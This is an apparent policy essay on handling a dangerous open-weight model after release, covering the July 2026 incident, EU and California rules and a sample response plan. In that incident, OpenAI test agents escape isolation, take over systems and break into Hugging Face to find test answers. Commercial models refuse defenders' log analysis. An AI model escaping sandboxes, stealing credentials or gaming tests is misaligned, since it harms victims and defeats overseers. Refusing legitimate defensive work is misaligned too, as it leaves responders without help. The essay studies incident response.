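The AI Act would cover the Chinese developer because it applies to any model made available in the EU, which according to De Gregorio includes publication on Hugging Face. But if the company has no office or customers in Europe, it could ignore the request with few consequences. Its own government could put more pressure on it, and so could American hosts by dropping its other models.

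The attack on day 60 would make investigation much easier, because police in Germany and the United States could treat the case as a crime. German investigators would need the American hub's download records, and formal requests for evidence from another country often take months. The hub could preserve the records within hours if somebody had told it which file to look at. This is one reason to contact the hub on day 40, even though nobody could compel it to act then.

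After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced an AI incident channel with China and a dialogue on the technology, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A US official could use the channel to tell China about the altered copy before the finding became public, and the Chinese side could bring in the developer. The channel connects only the two governments, so the German authorities, the hub and the evaluator would need their own contacts. Neither government would have to act on a warning.

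Past behaviour gives little reason to expect that one country's order will be enough. In mid-June, around the time of the order against Anthropic, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, according to National Law Review. Uren cites a July report by UK AISI that put the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the US shuts down a closed model, people elsewhere may therefore be able to download something similar in less than a year.

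On day 40 the hub's government is probably best placed to lead containment, because it is closest to the file and the records. After the attack, the victim's government has a better claim to lead the investigation. The developer's government matters most for the next version. This split follows each government's powers, but it leaves nobody responsible for keeping the three efforts from interfering with one another. If China had the developer delete its page on day 41, for example, the hub's evidence about Model X could disappear before the American or German investigators asked for it.

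American leadership would also meet some resistance abroad after the June order. European officials who worry about depending on Washington may cooperate more readily if the request to suspend Model X comes with evidence they can test independently.

### A division of roles for the first 72 hours

Xiyue (2026) makes the most direct proposal for organising such a response in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a blog post that Xiyue describes as an early-stage proposal meant to elicit criticism. It divides the work between the laboratory that holds the evidence, an independent evaluator, the officials with authority to act, and the institutions responsible for public oversight. Xiyue argues that the expertise already exists but that these groups lack a trusted, pre-arranged connection.

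The proposal covers a hypothetical incident inside a laboratory, where a model may have produced a new exploit and evaded monitoring. In the Model X case, the means and authority to respond are divided differently.

| Hours | Xiyue's division of work | What changes for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The laboratory saves logs and model versions, and pauses access | The hub has the file and the download records, and only the hub can pause downloads |
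| 6–24 | An independent evaluator checks the laboratory's account | An outside evaluator raised the alarm, so a second one has to check the first |
| 24–48 | Experts diagnose and accountable officials decide | Officials in several countries each decide for the parties they can reach |
| 48–72 | Officials tell the public, and use a prepared channel to foreign governments before blaming anyone abroad | The hub and developer are in different countries, so foreign contacts are needed from the first hours |

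Xiyue's first concern is that the laboratory will have the fastest access to the evidence and strong reasons to settle on a convenient explanation. This conflict of interest is weaker with open weights because the developer cannot stop others from testing the model. But the evaluator may also have a conflict of interest. A small organisation that has found something alarming gains attention if the finding is true, and it may have spent weeks on a test nobody else has tried. Xiyue's rule against certifying one's own account should therefore apply to whoever makes the claim.

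Separating diagnosis from decision makes sense. Experts can establish that untrained people do better with the altered copy than with a search engine. They cannot settle whether that justifies removing a whole family of models that thousands of people use lawfully, because the answer depends on which trade-offs society should accept. Xiyue gives that choice to accountable officials, who should record what they decided, on what basis and when.

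Xiyue's officials have the power to halt access, but they probably don't have it for Model X on day 40. The decision would fall to the hub's staff, who are accountable to their employer. An agreement made beforehand could reduce this problem. A hub could promise to suspend a file for several days if a named evaluator and a named official both asked in writing, and to restore it if a second test failed to confirm the danger. The official would then be accountable for the request and the hub for carrying it out, without a new law. An uploader could still object that the government was getting by agreement what it could not order, so the agreement would need a short time limit and a way to appeal.

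Xiyue also recommends that reports state their uncertainty, including confidence levels and any disagreement among investigators. This would be especially useful when reports are shared across borders. Suppose the first laboratory finds that novices succeed in 40% of attempts with the altered copy, and the second finds 25%. If the first report had presented 40% as settled, a sceptical government could treat the lower figure as a refutation. If the report had instead given a range and explained its method, both results might support a temporary suspension.

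Xiyue would share information according to what each group needs. For Model X, hubs and hosts would receive the file's hashes privately, while evaluators and officials would see the dangerous details. The public would learn that a review had begun, who was conducting it and when to expect an update.

Someone still has to bring the hub, the developer and the governments together in the first hour, and it does not need to be the government with the most legal power. An AI safety institute in a country that is home to neither the developer nor the hub could repeat the test on its own copy of the weights, send the result to each government, and keep a single record of who had agreed to do what. It could not give orders, and its influence would depend on all of them having agreed beforehand to take its call.

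## Does planning ahead work better than improvising?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the hub that might have to act first against a model like the invented Model X. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. This was a break-in rather than a dangerous download, but both companies have described their responses in enough detail to separate what they had prepared from what their staff improvised.

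### What Hugging Face had prepared

Hugging Face had put most of its preparation into detection. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company already used language models to separate warning signs from noise in its security data, and this system uncovered the intrusion. Staff then took steps that most cybersecurity plans would include. They closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, hired outside specialists and informed law enforcement.

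The company was less prepared to act on the warnings quickly. According to its technical timeline of 27 July, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority, and nobody put them together while the attack was under way.

The agents obtained their first secrets from a production machine early on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. They carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 actions on Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

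A weekend drill would probably have exposed this gap. The evaluator's warning about Model X could be delayed in the same way if it arrived on a Saturday when the only person who understood it was off duty.

### What its staff improvised

The attack left too many records for people to read by hand, so the responders used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the material included real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and that they refused much of the work.

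The team then moved the work to an NVIDIA-compressed version of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. According to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the model deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted. noze reports that after reproducing the agents' encryption key, the responders found four times as many secrets in the logs as a simple search had. Hugging Face estimates that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

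The switch succeeded because the company already had suitable hardware, staff who run models for a living, and detailed logs. It was also lucky that Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. A small firm with the same problem might not have had a machine large enough to run the model. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for such organisations.

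Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". This keeps a team from being locked out by safeguards and lets it keep attackers' data and any stolen credentials on its own machines. Vetting would probably mean giving the model the logs of an old incident, comparing its answers with the investigators' findings, and checking that it runs fast enough on the available hardware. noze recommends naming the fallback model in the incident response plan and testing it in advance.

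Responders could also arrange access to the commercial models in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their most capable cybersecurity models to approved users. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Earlier approval might have prevented some of the refusals, though the attack data would still have left Hugging Face's systems.

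Such approval is hard to obtain during an emergency. CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating them as defenders, so a provider has good reason to doubt an urgent request from someone it has never checked. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can use capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, argued that companies should control who gets access to these abilities rather than simply remove the safeguards. Hugging Face also said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

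This is one case, and Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. The refusals slowed the investigation, but Hugging Face did not disclose by how much. There is no sign that the refusals prolonged the break-in, which ended when the security team cut off the agents' network access.

A similar delay could matter more with Model X, because responders need a diagnosis before they can decide what to remove. A laboratory repeating the evaluator's test might have to grade thousands of answers about a dangerous task. If it relied on a commercial model to grade them, it could run into the same refusals.

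### OpenAI had a plan too

Before the attack, OpenAI had told outsiders about its response plan and on-call staff. Its own account of the weeks before the break-in shows that outsiders can predict little from such a description.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a flaw that OpenAI did not yet know about.

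Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after another alert on 19 July. OpenAI had people on duty both times, but they saw an oddly behaving test in June and an emergency in July. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI is now adding a protocol to its plan for incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, how serious each one is, and which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Responders need these details in the first hour, but a company can have a plan that doesn't settle them for the emergency it faces.

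The new triggers include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. They fit the July incident closely, but none of them would apply to a stranger's altered copy of gpt-oss. If companies revise their plans only after something has gone wrong, the plans will tend to fit the last incident. OpenAI could partly avoid this by adding a trigger for outside reports that one of its published models has a new dangerous ability.

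The two companies also had different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it and announced this on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

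If the evaluator, the hub and the developer agreed in advance how to share evidence about Model X, they would not have to rely on such an accident. A similar agreement would have brought OpenAI and Hugging Face together sooner only if OpenAI's staff had also realised that their agents had left the test environment.

### What studies of cyberattacks can show

Two large studies link security practices to company outcomes. Neither assigned some firms to prepare and others to improvise, so the differences they report may have causes other than planning.

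A 2025 study by Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, found that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 firms without drills had such an event, 87 of every 1,000 firms with drills would. Computer Weekly reports that Marsh compared thousands of organisations' assessments of their own security with insurance claims.

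IBM's annual study of data breach costs analyses data that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, compiles independently, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition covers 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The average breach cost $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million a year earlier.

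| Practice | Who measured it | What changed | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exercises and breach drills | Marsh, from firms' self-assessments and insurance claims | Chance of a material cyber event | 13% lower |
| Extensive use of AI and automation in security | IBM and Ponemon, from breached firms | Average cost of a breach | $1.93 million lower |
| Use of AI in security | IBM and Ponemon, from breached firms | Time taken to deal with a breach, 247 days on average | 65 days shorter |
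| Building security checks into software development | IBM and Ponemon, from breached firms | Average cost of a breach | $253,805 lower |

The cost saving from AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), and the delay figures come from eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The last row comes from Cycode, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the result.

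Only Marsh's figure concerns rehearsed plans. It shows that firms that practised had fewer serious events, although plans are not mainly meant to prevent them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* calls this perhaps the study's most surprising finding, because the analysis was mainly about preventing breaches.

Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh McLennan's cyber practice, attributes the result to planning, which he says encourages good security behaviour and stronger protective measures. A drill may well reveal that nobody has installed an update or that half the staff share a password. Another possible explanation is that well-run firms hold more drills and suffer fewer breaches, without one causing the other.

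Good management alone could easily produce the whole effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose drills do nothing, and well-run firms have an 8% chance of a serious event each year while other firms have a 10% chance. Suppose also that well-run firms make up 80% of those that hold drills but only 20% of those that don't. The average risk is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 10% = 8.4% for firms with drills and 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 10% = 9.6% for firms without. The risk is 12.5% lower for firms with drills, almost the same as Marsh's result.

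Drills may still be useful, but 13% is small enough that a modest difference in management could explain it. Marsh also sells insurance and risk advice, so it has a commercial reason to encourage planning. A better test would compare how quickly firms with and without rehearsed response plans contained similar attacks.

IBM's study does cover what happens after a breach, but the size of the saving depends heavily on the comparison. Cycode reports that IBM examined 30 factors that raise or lower the cost of a breach, and that building security into software development saved the most, at $253,805. Security AI was also among the strongest factors, so it saved less than that by this measure, yet IBM's headline figure for extensive use of AI and automation is $1.93 million. The two figures must come from different calculations, and a company that read only the headline could greatly overestimate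 its savings. IBM also sells security products, and companies that can afford extensive automation probably have better staff and equipment too.

The practice that saved the most in the ranking takes effect before an attack. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for Model X, in which finding the danger early prevented far more downloads than removing the model promptly.

The 65 days are probably the most useful evidence here for open weights, because they concern delay. But they measure the time until a company has regained control of its own systems, and nobody can regain control of downloaded copies of Model X. Also, a firm that prepares for a data breach protects itself, while the victims of an attack that uses Model X may have no connection to the developer or the hub. A company would therefore gain less from paying for planning, even if it were sure that planning worked.

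The speed of the improvised shutdown in June 2026 says little about Model X, because Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 itself.

### Giving defenders a head start

Planning can still help after containment has failed if it lets defenders protect themselves sooner. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes a simple formula for a related case, in which a developer gives its model to selected defenders before releasing the weights to everyone. The defenders gain a useful head start only if they are protected before the release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere.

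The probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The average time for either group is one divided by its rate. The paper's illustrative values are 2.5 for defenders, or an average of just under five months, and 0.95 for attackers, or a little over a year.

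| Head start | Defenders' average deployment time | Chance that they finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4.8 months | 42% |
| Six months | 4.8 months | 60% |
| Three months | 2.4 months | 65% |

In this example, halving the time that defenders need helps slightly more than doubling the length of their head start. Defenders could save time by agreeing in advance who receives the model, which systems they will protect first and who may approve an urgent change. They can make these plans before they know which model will be dangerous.

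A long head start may help very little if defenders are slow. In the paper's example of a one-year period, defenders take two years on average and attackers need only three months to find a substitute. The defenders have about an 11% chance of finishing in time, and an unlimited head start would raise it only to one in nine (11.1%).

The paper's values are assumptions, not measurements, and the formula leaves out leaks and protective measures that don't work. It also applies only before the weights are public. By day 40 some attackers may have Model X, so its developer can no longer give defenders exclusive use of it. A quick warning can still reduce the harm, because many attackers will need time to learn what the model can do and prepare an attack. The developer could use the formula more directly for its next model, by first working out how long defenders need and then choosing a release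 date.

The defenders' speed also matters after an open release. The paper compares giving defenders a head start with immediately releasing a model whose safeguards are on by default. When it assumes that both sides need time to put the model to use, immediate release does better only if defenders can use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers can. A developer who argues that openness helps defenders therefore needs evidence about how quickly they will use the model.

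### What to prepare and what to leave open

Preparation is most valuable for arrangements that take longer to set up than an emergency allows. A hub can suspend a file in minutes, but it may need weeks to find a laboratory it trusts, agree on what counts as a confirmed result and decide who may authorise a suspension. Similarly, Hugging Face's staff could install a fallback model during the emergency only because they already had the hardware and the skills.

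Responders have to improvise when a decision depends on facts that don't exist yet. For example, they can't decide in advance which derivatives of a model to remove, because nobody has made them yet.

| Part of the response | What to settle beforehand | What to work out at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the warning | Who is on duty every day, and which findings they must pass on | Whether an unfamiliar finding is serious enough |
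| Confirming the danger | A second laboratory, test sets, hardware and a fallback model | What the uploader changed, and whether others can repeat it |
| Saving evidence | Which records the hub will copy, and who may see them | Which accounts and files are connected |
| Suspending files | Contacts at each hub and host, and conditions for a temporary suspension | How many related models to include, and what to do if a site refuses |
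| Warning defenders | Names, secure channels and agreed limits on sharing | Which defenders can block this particular attack |

Planning probably helps most with the first two rows. In both July incidents, alerts did not lead to action quickly enough, which gave the agents more time. With Model X, more people download the file while its developer checks whether the warning is real. Planning also helps a great deal with saving evidence, because mistakes there are hard to reverse. A hub can restore a suspended model after a false alarm, but it may never recover deleted download records.

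Planning helps less in the fourth row because, in the earlier calculation, most downloads of Model X happen before anyone reports the danger. A quick suspension does more against a new derivative, but a longer list of contacts will not help with a site whose owners don't want to cooperate.

The last row depends on what the model can do, because a list of contacts helps most when defenders control something the attack needs. An organisation could prepare for other attacks by keeping in touch with a few specialists in biology, chemistry and network security, without knowing which it will need.

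An organisation can prepare its staff to improvise by making parts of the plan fail during a drill. For Model X, the drill could begin on a Saturday, with the usual lead on holiday. The commercial model the laboratory relies on for grading would refuse, the hub's named contact would not answer, and a renamed copy would appear on another site two hours after the first had gone. If staff found another way to repeat the test and reach the hub, the organisation would learn more than from a drill that followed the plan exactly. If they could not, it would know which arrangement to make next.

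## Should a response plan be required before weights are released?

A company can rehearse a response only if it has a plan. The European Union and California both require some AI developers to prepare for incidents, but neither requires them to plan for weights that other people have already downloaded.

### What the EU and California require now

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories face less administrative work than companies that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

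Several measures in the Code together outline a response procedure. Before release, a company records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to update its risk report if one of those conditions comes true. A near miss involving the model or a similar one can also trigger an update, as can further training that changes what the model can do. If the company then finds the risk unacceptable, its options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

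The evaluator's finding about Model X would probably start this process on day 40, even though nobody has been harmed. But the Code sets no deadline for the update beyond a "reasonable amount of time", and it doesn't explain how to recall weights. Its commitments on responsibility and incident reporting don't mention rehearsals or a contact at a model hub.

Companies must also put someone in charge of managing serious incidents. They can meet the Code's standard by choosing an executive who runs the business activity that creates the risk, such as the head of product. A different executive, who doesn't run that kind of activity, must monitor the process. For Model X, the person who decides whether to ask for the model's removal could therefore be the executive whom removal would hurt most.

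California's SB 53 comes closer to explicitly requiring a response plan. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, so it covers open releases.

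However, the law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

Discovering that a published model has a dangerous ability is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to events that already qualify as one, so a test result alone would probably not trigger it.

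Even an attack might fall outside the law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If people used the altered Model X to direct an attack on a power company, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

Two other provisions would help the evaluator. When developers release a new model covered by the law, they must publish a way for people to contact them, and California's Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from the public. But the office only has to review reports from developers.

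| Question | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company prepare a response? | It must put an executive in charge of responding to serious incidents | It must publish its approach to critical safety incidents |
| Does a dangerous test result trigger action? | Probably, through an updated risk report | Probably not |
| Does it reach weights already released? | Yes | Yes for incidents, but release reports apply only to new or substantially modified models |
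| Does it require a rehearsal or a hub contact? | Not in its incident commitments | No |

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement of the EU rules begins in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, but a company can meet it without having planned what to do next.

Model X may fall outside both the EU and the California rules. Engineers often estimate the computing used in training as six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. If Model X has eight billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. California's threshold of 10^26 is about 140 times that total. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, about 14 times the total, though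 the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities.

### What the proposals would add

Most proposals for open weights focus on the decision to release them. US policy doesn't cover even that step, because the government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press.

In an early proposal, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned that open release has no "undo" function. They recommended that developers test how others could modify a model for misuse, then consider releasing it in stages. They came closest to proposing a response plan when they discussed liability, suggesting that a developer could show due care partly by "maintaining their ability to limit harms that occur post-release". A developer releasing open weights would have to arrange much of that ability with model hubs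 and hosting firms before the upload.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "staged-release playbook" for developers. Most models could stay open. If a model were above a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank control access to their data. The playbook sets out who receives the weights, while government would be responsible for the response. National cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies would set up AI response teams, hold joint drills and agree protocols with other countries.

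*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* covers only testing. It proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they run any tests, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Its example attackers include a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months with little money and a five-person criminal group that has rented tools and wants quick returns. A model that adds little for the graduate, who already knows the science, might help the criminals a great deal.

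Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the government should prepare by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) build evaluations for open models that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. They argue that officials cannot create standards at the last minute, and that without standards a frightened government will turn to national security agencies and ban open releases. Companies that publish weights therefore have their own reason to support preparation.

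The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A schedule helps businesses that build on the models, but it also puts pressure on companies to publish on time. Lawmakers could easily add a response plan to the conditions.

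| Proposal | What developers would do before release | Does it ask for a response plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Assess risks, including modification, and consider staged release | Partly, as evidence of due care |
| Özcan and colleagues | Match access to demonstrated safety | Yes, from government agencies |
| *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* | Describe likely attackers before testing | No, testing only |
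| Leicht and Phillips-Robins | Submit models to government evaluations built in advance | No, though they want defences ready too |
| Manhattan Institute | Pass independent evaluations | No, its central condition is testing |

### The argument for requiring a plan

None of these authors makes the full case for requiring developers to have a response plan, but their work supports parts of it. The argument rests on four claims:

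- People will discover some dangerous abilities only after release.
- Some steps can still reduce the harm at that point.
- Those steps work better when responders take them quickly.
- Preparation makes responders quicker.

If all four claims are true, the developer should prepare before uploading the weights, because it loses most of its control afterwards. There is a serious objection to each claim.

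Testing before release cannot find everything, so some dangers may be discovered only afterward. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

The main objection to requiring a plan is the lack of cases. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and the later tests by Mindgard and the Financial Times did not measure uplift. But few people have run the trials with novices that would reveal uplift, so the lack of findings is weak evidence of safety. Still, without such findings, nobody can say how often a plan would be needed.

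Developers can help respond to an incident even after the weights are public. A developer has the original test results and the hashes, knows its business customers, and decides when to publish the next version. It can also refuse to upload to a hub that has no emergency contact. This partly answers the objection that requiring a plan from developers puts the duty on the wrong party, since a determined attacker may already have the file, and the hub, hosting firms and governments carry out most of the remaining steps. Lawmakers could answer the rest of the objection by placing a matching duty on large hubs.

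In the earlier download calculation, removing Model X on day 41 instead of day 61 prevented only 8% of expected downloads. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that biological defences such as vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take a long time to build, so a warning three weeks earlier may not help much. They contrast this with cybersecurity, where companies such as Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks' notice may have been enough. A fast response is therefore most valuable against software attacks, new derivatives and the loss of evidence. For biology, a response plan cannot replace public health preparation or keeping dangerous abilities out of the released weights.

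OpenAI had a response plan but missed the significance of early warnings in June 2026, while Hugging Face's staff improvised well. The studies of cyberattacks do not settle whether planning works better than improvising. The best argument for requiring a plan is that no company can find a second laboratory and agree on terms with a model hub in one weekend. A requirement should therefore focus on making such arrangements before release, since a company could write a long plan without making any of them.

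### When a plan would be worth its cost

An invented example shows which claim matters most. Suppose a plan and its drills cost a company $150,000 for each model. If somebody discovers a serious danger after release, suppose there is a 5% chance that it leads to an attack causing $1 billion in damage, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk. If prompt action reduces that chance by 8%, in line with the downloads it prevents, the expected saving is

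0.05 × 0.08 × $1 billion = $4 million.

The plan would pay for itself if more than 3.75% of covered releases led to such a discovery ($150,000 ÷ $4 million), or about one in 27.

But people who download a model late are probably less dangerous than those who got it in the first week. If prompt action reduces the chance of an attack by only 1%, the saving falls to $500,000, and the plan pays for itself only if at least 30% of covered releases turn out to be dangerous. Few regulators would allow releases that were this likely to be dangerous. The case for a requirement therefore depends heavily on what the response can still achieve, and a plan that includes warnings to defenders is more likely to be worth its cost than one that only removes files.

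The calculation is also a reason to limit the requirement to models with a realistic chance of causing serious harm, since preparing a plan for every model on Hugging Face would be expensive and prevent little harm.

### Objections to a legal requirement

**Foreign developers may ignore the requirement.** The European Commission's list of companies that have signed the Code includes Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. A rule that reached only American and European companies would miss the largest share of downloads and might push users towards developers with no response plan.

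Tech Policy Press replies that most people get weights from a hub or run them on a cloud service, and US law can reach both. The government could also make compliance a condition of access to the American market. Hubs could apply a planning rule more easily than a ban, because they would check for a plan before an upload instead of searching for copies afterwards. Some Chinese developers might comply readily. Z.AI has already reported a live drill and a named incident commander, which several Western developers have not. A company that refused could still use a hub outside US jurisdiction, so the rule would only reduce the problem.

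**Small developers may not be able to afford a response plan.** Both existing regimes include provisions to protect them. California's most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies.

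However, a small model may become dangerous after specialist training, as Model X does. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies could pose catastrophic risks in future and might require another law. A better rule would depend on what a model can do, requiring a plan if the model came close to a danger threshold after testers had tried to remove its safeguards. Small companies could share a second laboratory and a standard template, and hubs could maintain a single list of contacts. Hobbyists who upload altered copies will not run drills, so the original developer's plan should cover derivatives.

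**Required plans may become a formality.** Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited", finds that it matches ten principles for governing advanced AI only partially or vaguely, and raises the question of whether rules centred on disclosure are enough. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because large developers must comply with their own published frameworks. A company that promises to answer every warning within two hours breaks the law if it responds late, a risk it could probably avoid by promising only to respond "appropriately".

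Regulators can reduce this problem by setting the minimum details a plan must include themselves and testing them. For example, an official could send a message to the emergency address on a Saturday and record how long the company takes to answer, which would catch companies that have a written plan but nobody on duty.

**A plan may make a reckless release look safe.** A company could tell regulators that it had accepted a high risk because it had a recall procedure ready, or cite the plan in court as proof of due care. This is the most serious objection, because a plan that encouraged one dangerous release could do more harm than several good plans prevent.

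Regulators should first judge whether a release is acceptable on the assumption that the response will fail, and then require a plan only for models that pass. Özcan and colleagues state the underlying rule that a developer must not release a model it cannot release safely. The legal incentive is also weaker than it looks. Seger and colleagues note that courts could hold developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and a detailed plan for a particular danger would be good evidence that the company had foreseen it.

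### A one-page plan for Model X

The following plan contains the minimum that Model X's developer would need on day 40. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | What the plan states |
|---|---|
| Assumption behind the release | People with no training do no better at the listed dangerous tasks with Model X than with a search engine |
| When to open a case | Anyone credible reports that a copy of Model X contradicts this assumption; the duty officer replies within two hours, on any day |
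| When to ask hubs for a suspension | A quick retest finds at least half the reported effect; the hubs suspend the files for seven days while a second laboratory does a fuller test |
| When to call the police | Someone has used a copy in an attack or appears to be preparing one |
| Response lead | Head of security, with the chief lawyer as deputy; either can request a suspension without the product team's approval |
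| Other roles | Head of evaluations confirms the finding; records officer saves the evidence; communications director prepares the public notice |
| Contacts | Duty numbers for Hugging Face, Ollama, ModelScope and the five largest hosting firms; the national AI safety institute; a second laboratory; specialists in biology, chemistry and network security |
| Removal list | Hashes of the original and official compressed files; known derivatives, updated weekly; accounts that repackage the most models |
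| Order of removal | Hubs save upload and download records first, then disable the files |
| Next version | The company publishes no successor until it closes the case |
| Rehearsal | Third Saturday before release, with the hub taking part, then every six months |
| When to close the case | The listed hubs have acted, defenders have confirmed the warning, and an outside reviewer agrees |

The rule for suspension is meant to let the company act before a full trial ends. Suppose untrained people succeed at the dangerous task 10% of the time with a search engine, and the evaluator reports 40% with the altered copy, a gain of 30 percentage points. If a quick retest finds 25%, the gain is 15 points, exactly half the reported gain, so the lead asks for a suspension. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but leave the file available for longer. The seven-day limit reduces the harm to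 lawful users if the suspension is a mistake.

The head of security leads the response because the head of product would have a stronger reason to delay. A small company might have to give one person several roles, but it should still name a deputy. The plan doesn't specify which derivatives of the model the hosting hubs should suspend, so the head of evaluations would need to decide that during the first day.

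The developer could publish most of this page. SB 53 lets companies redact safety documents to protect public safety or their own security, if they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule would let Model X's developer hide the duty numbers and the list of dangerous tasks while showing the public who leads the response and when the last drill took place.

### Who should check the plan?

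The hub should check the plan first, because several entries depend on its cooperation. Before accepting a model that needs a plan, Hugging Face could confirm that the listed contact number reaches its own duty staff, that it accepts the suspension terms, and that it took part in the rehearsal. It could do this under its existing terms of service, without a new law. But a hub benefits from hosting popular models, so it should not be the only judge.

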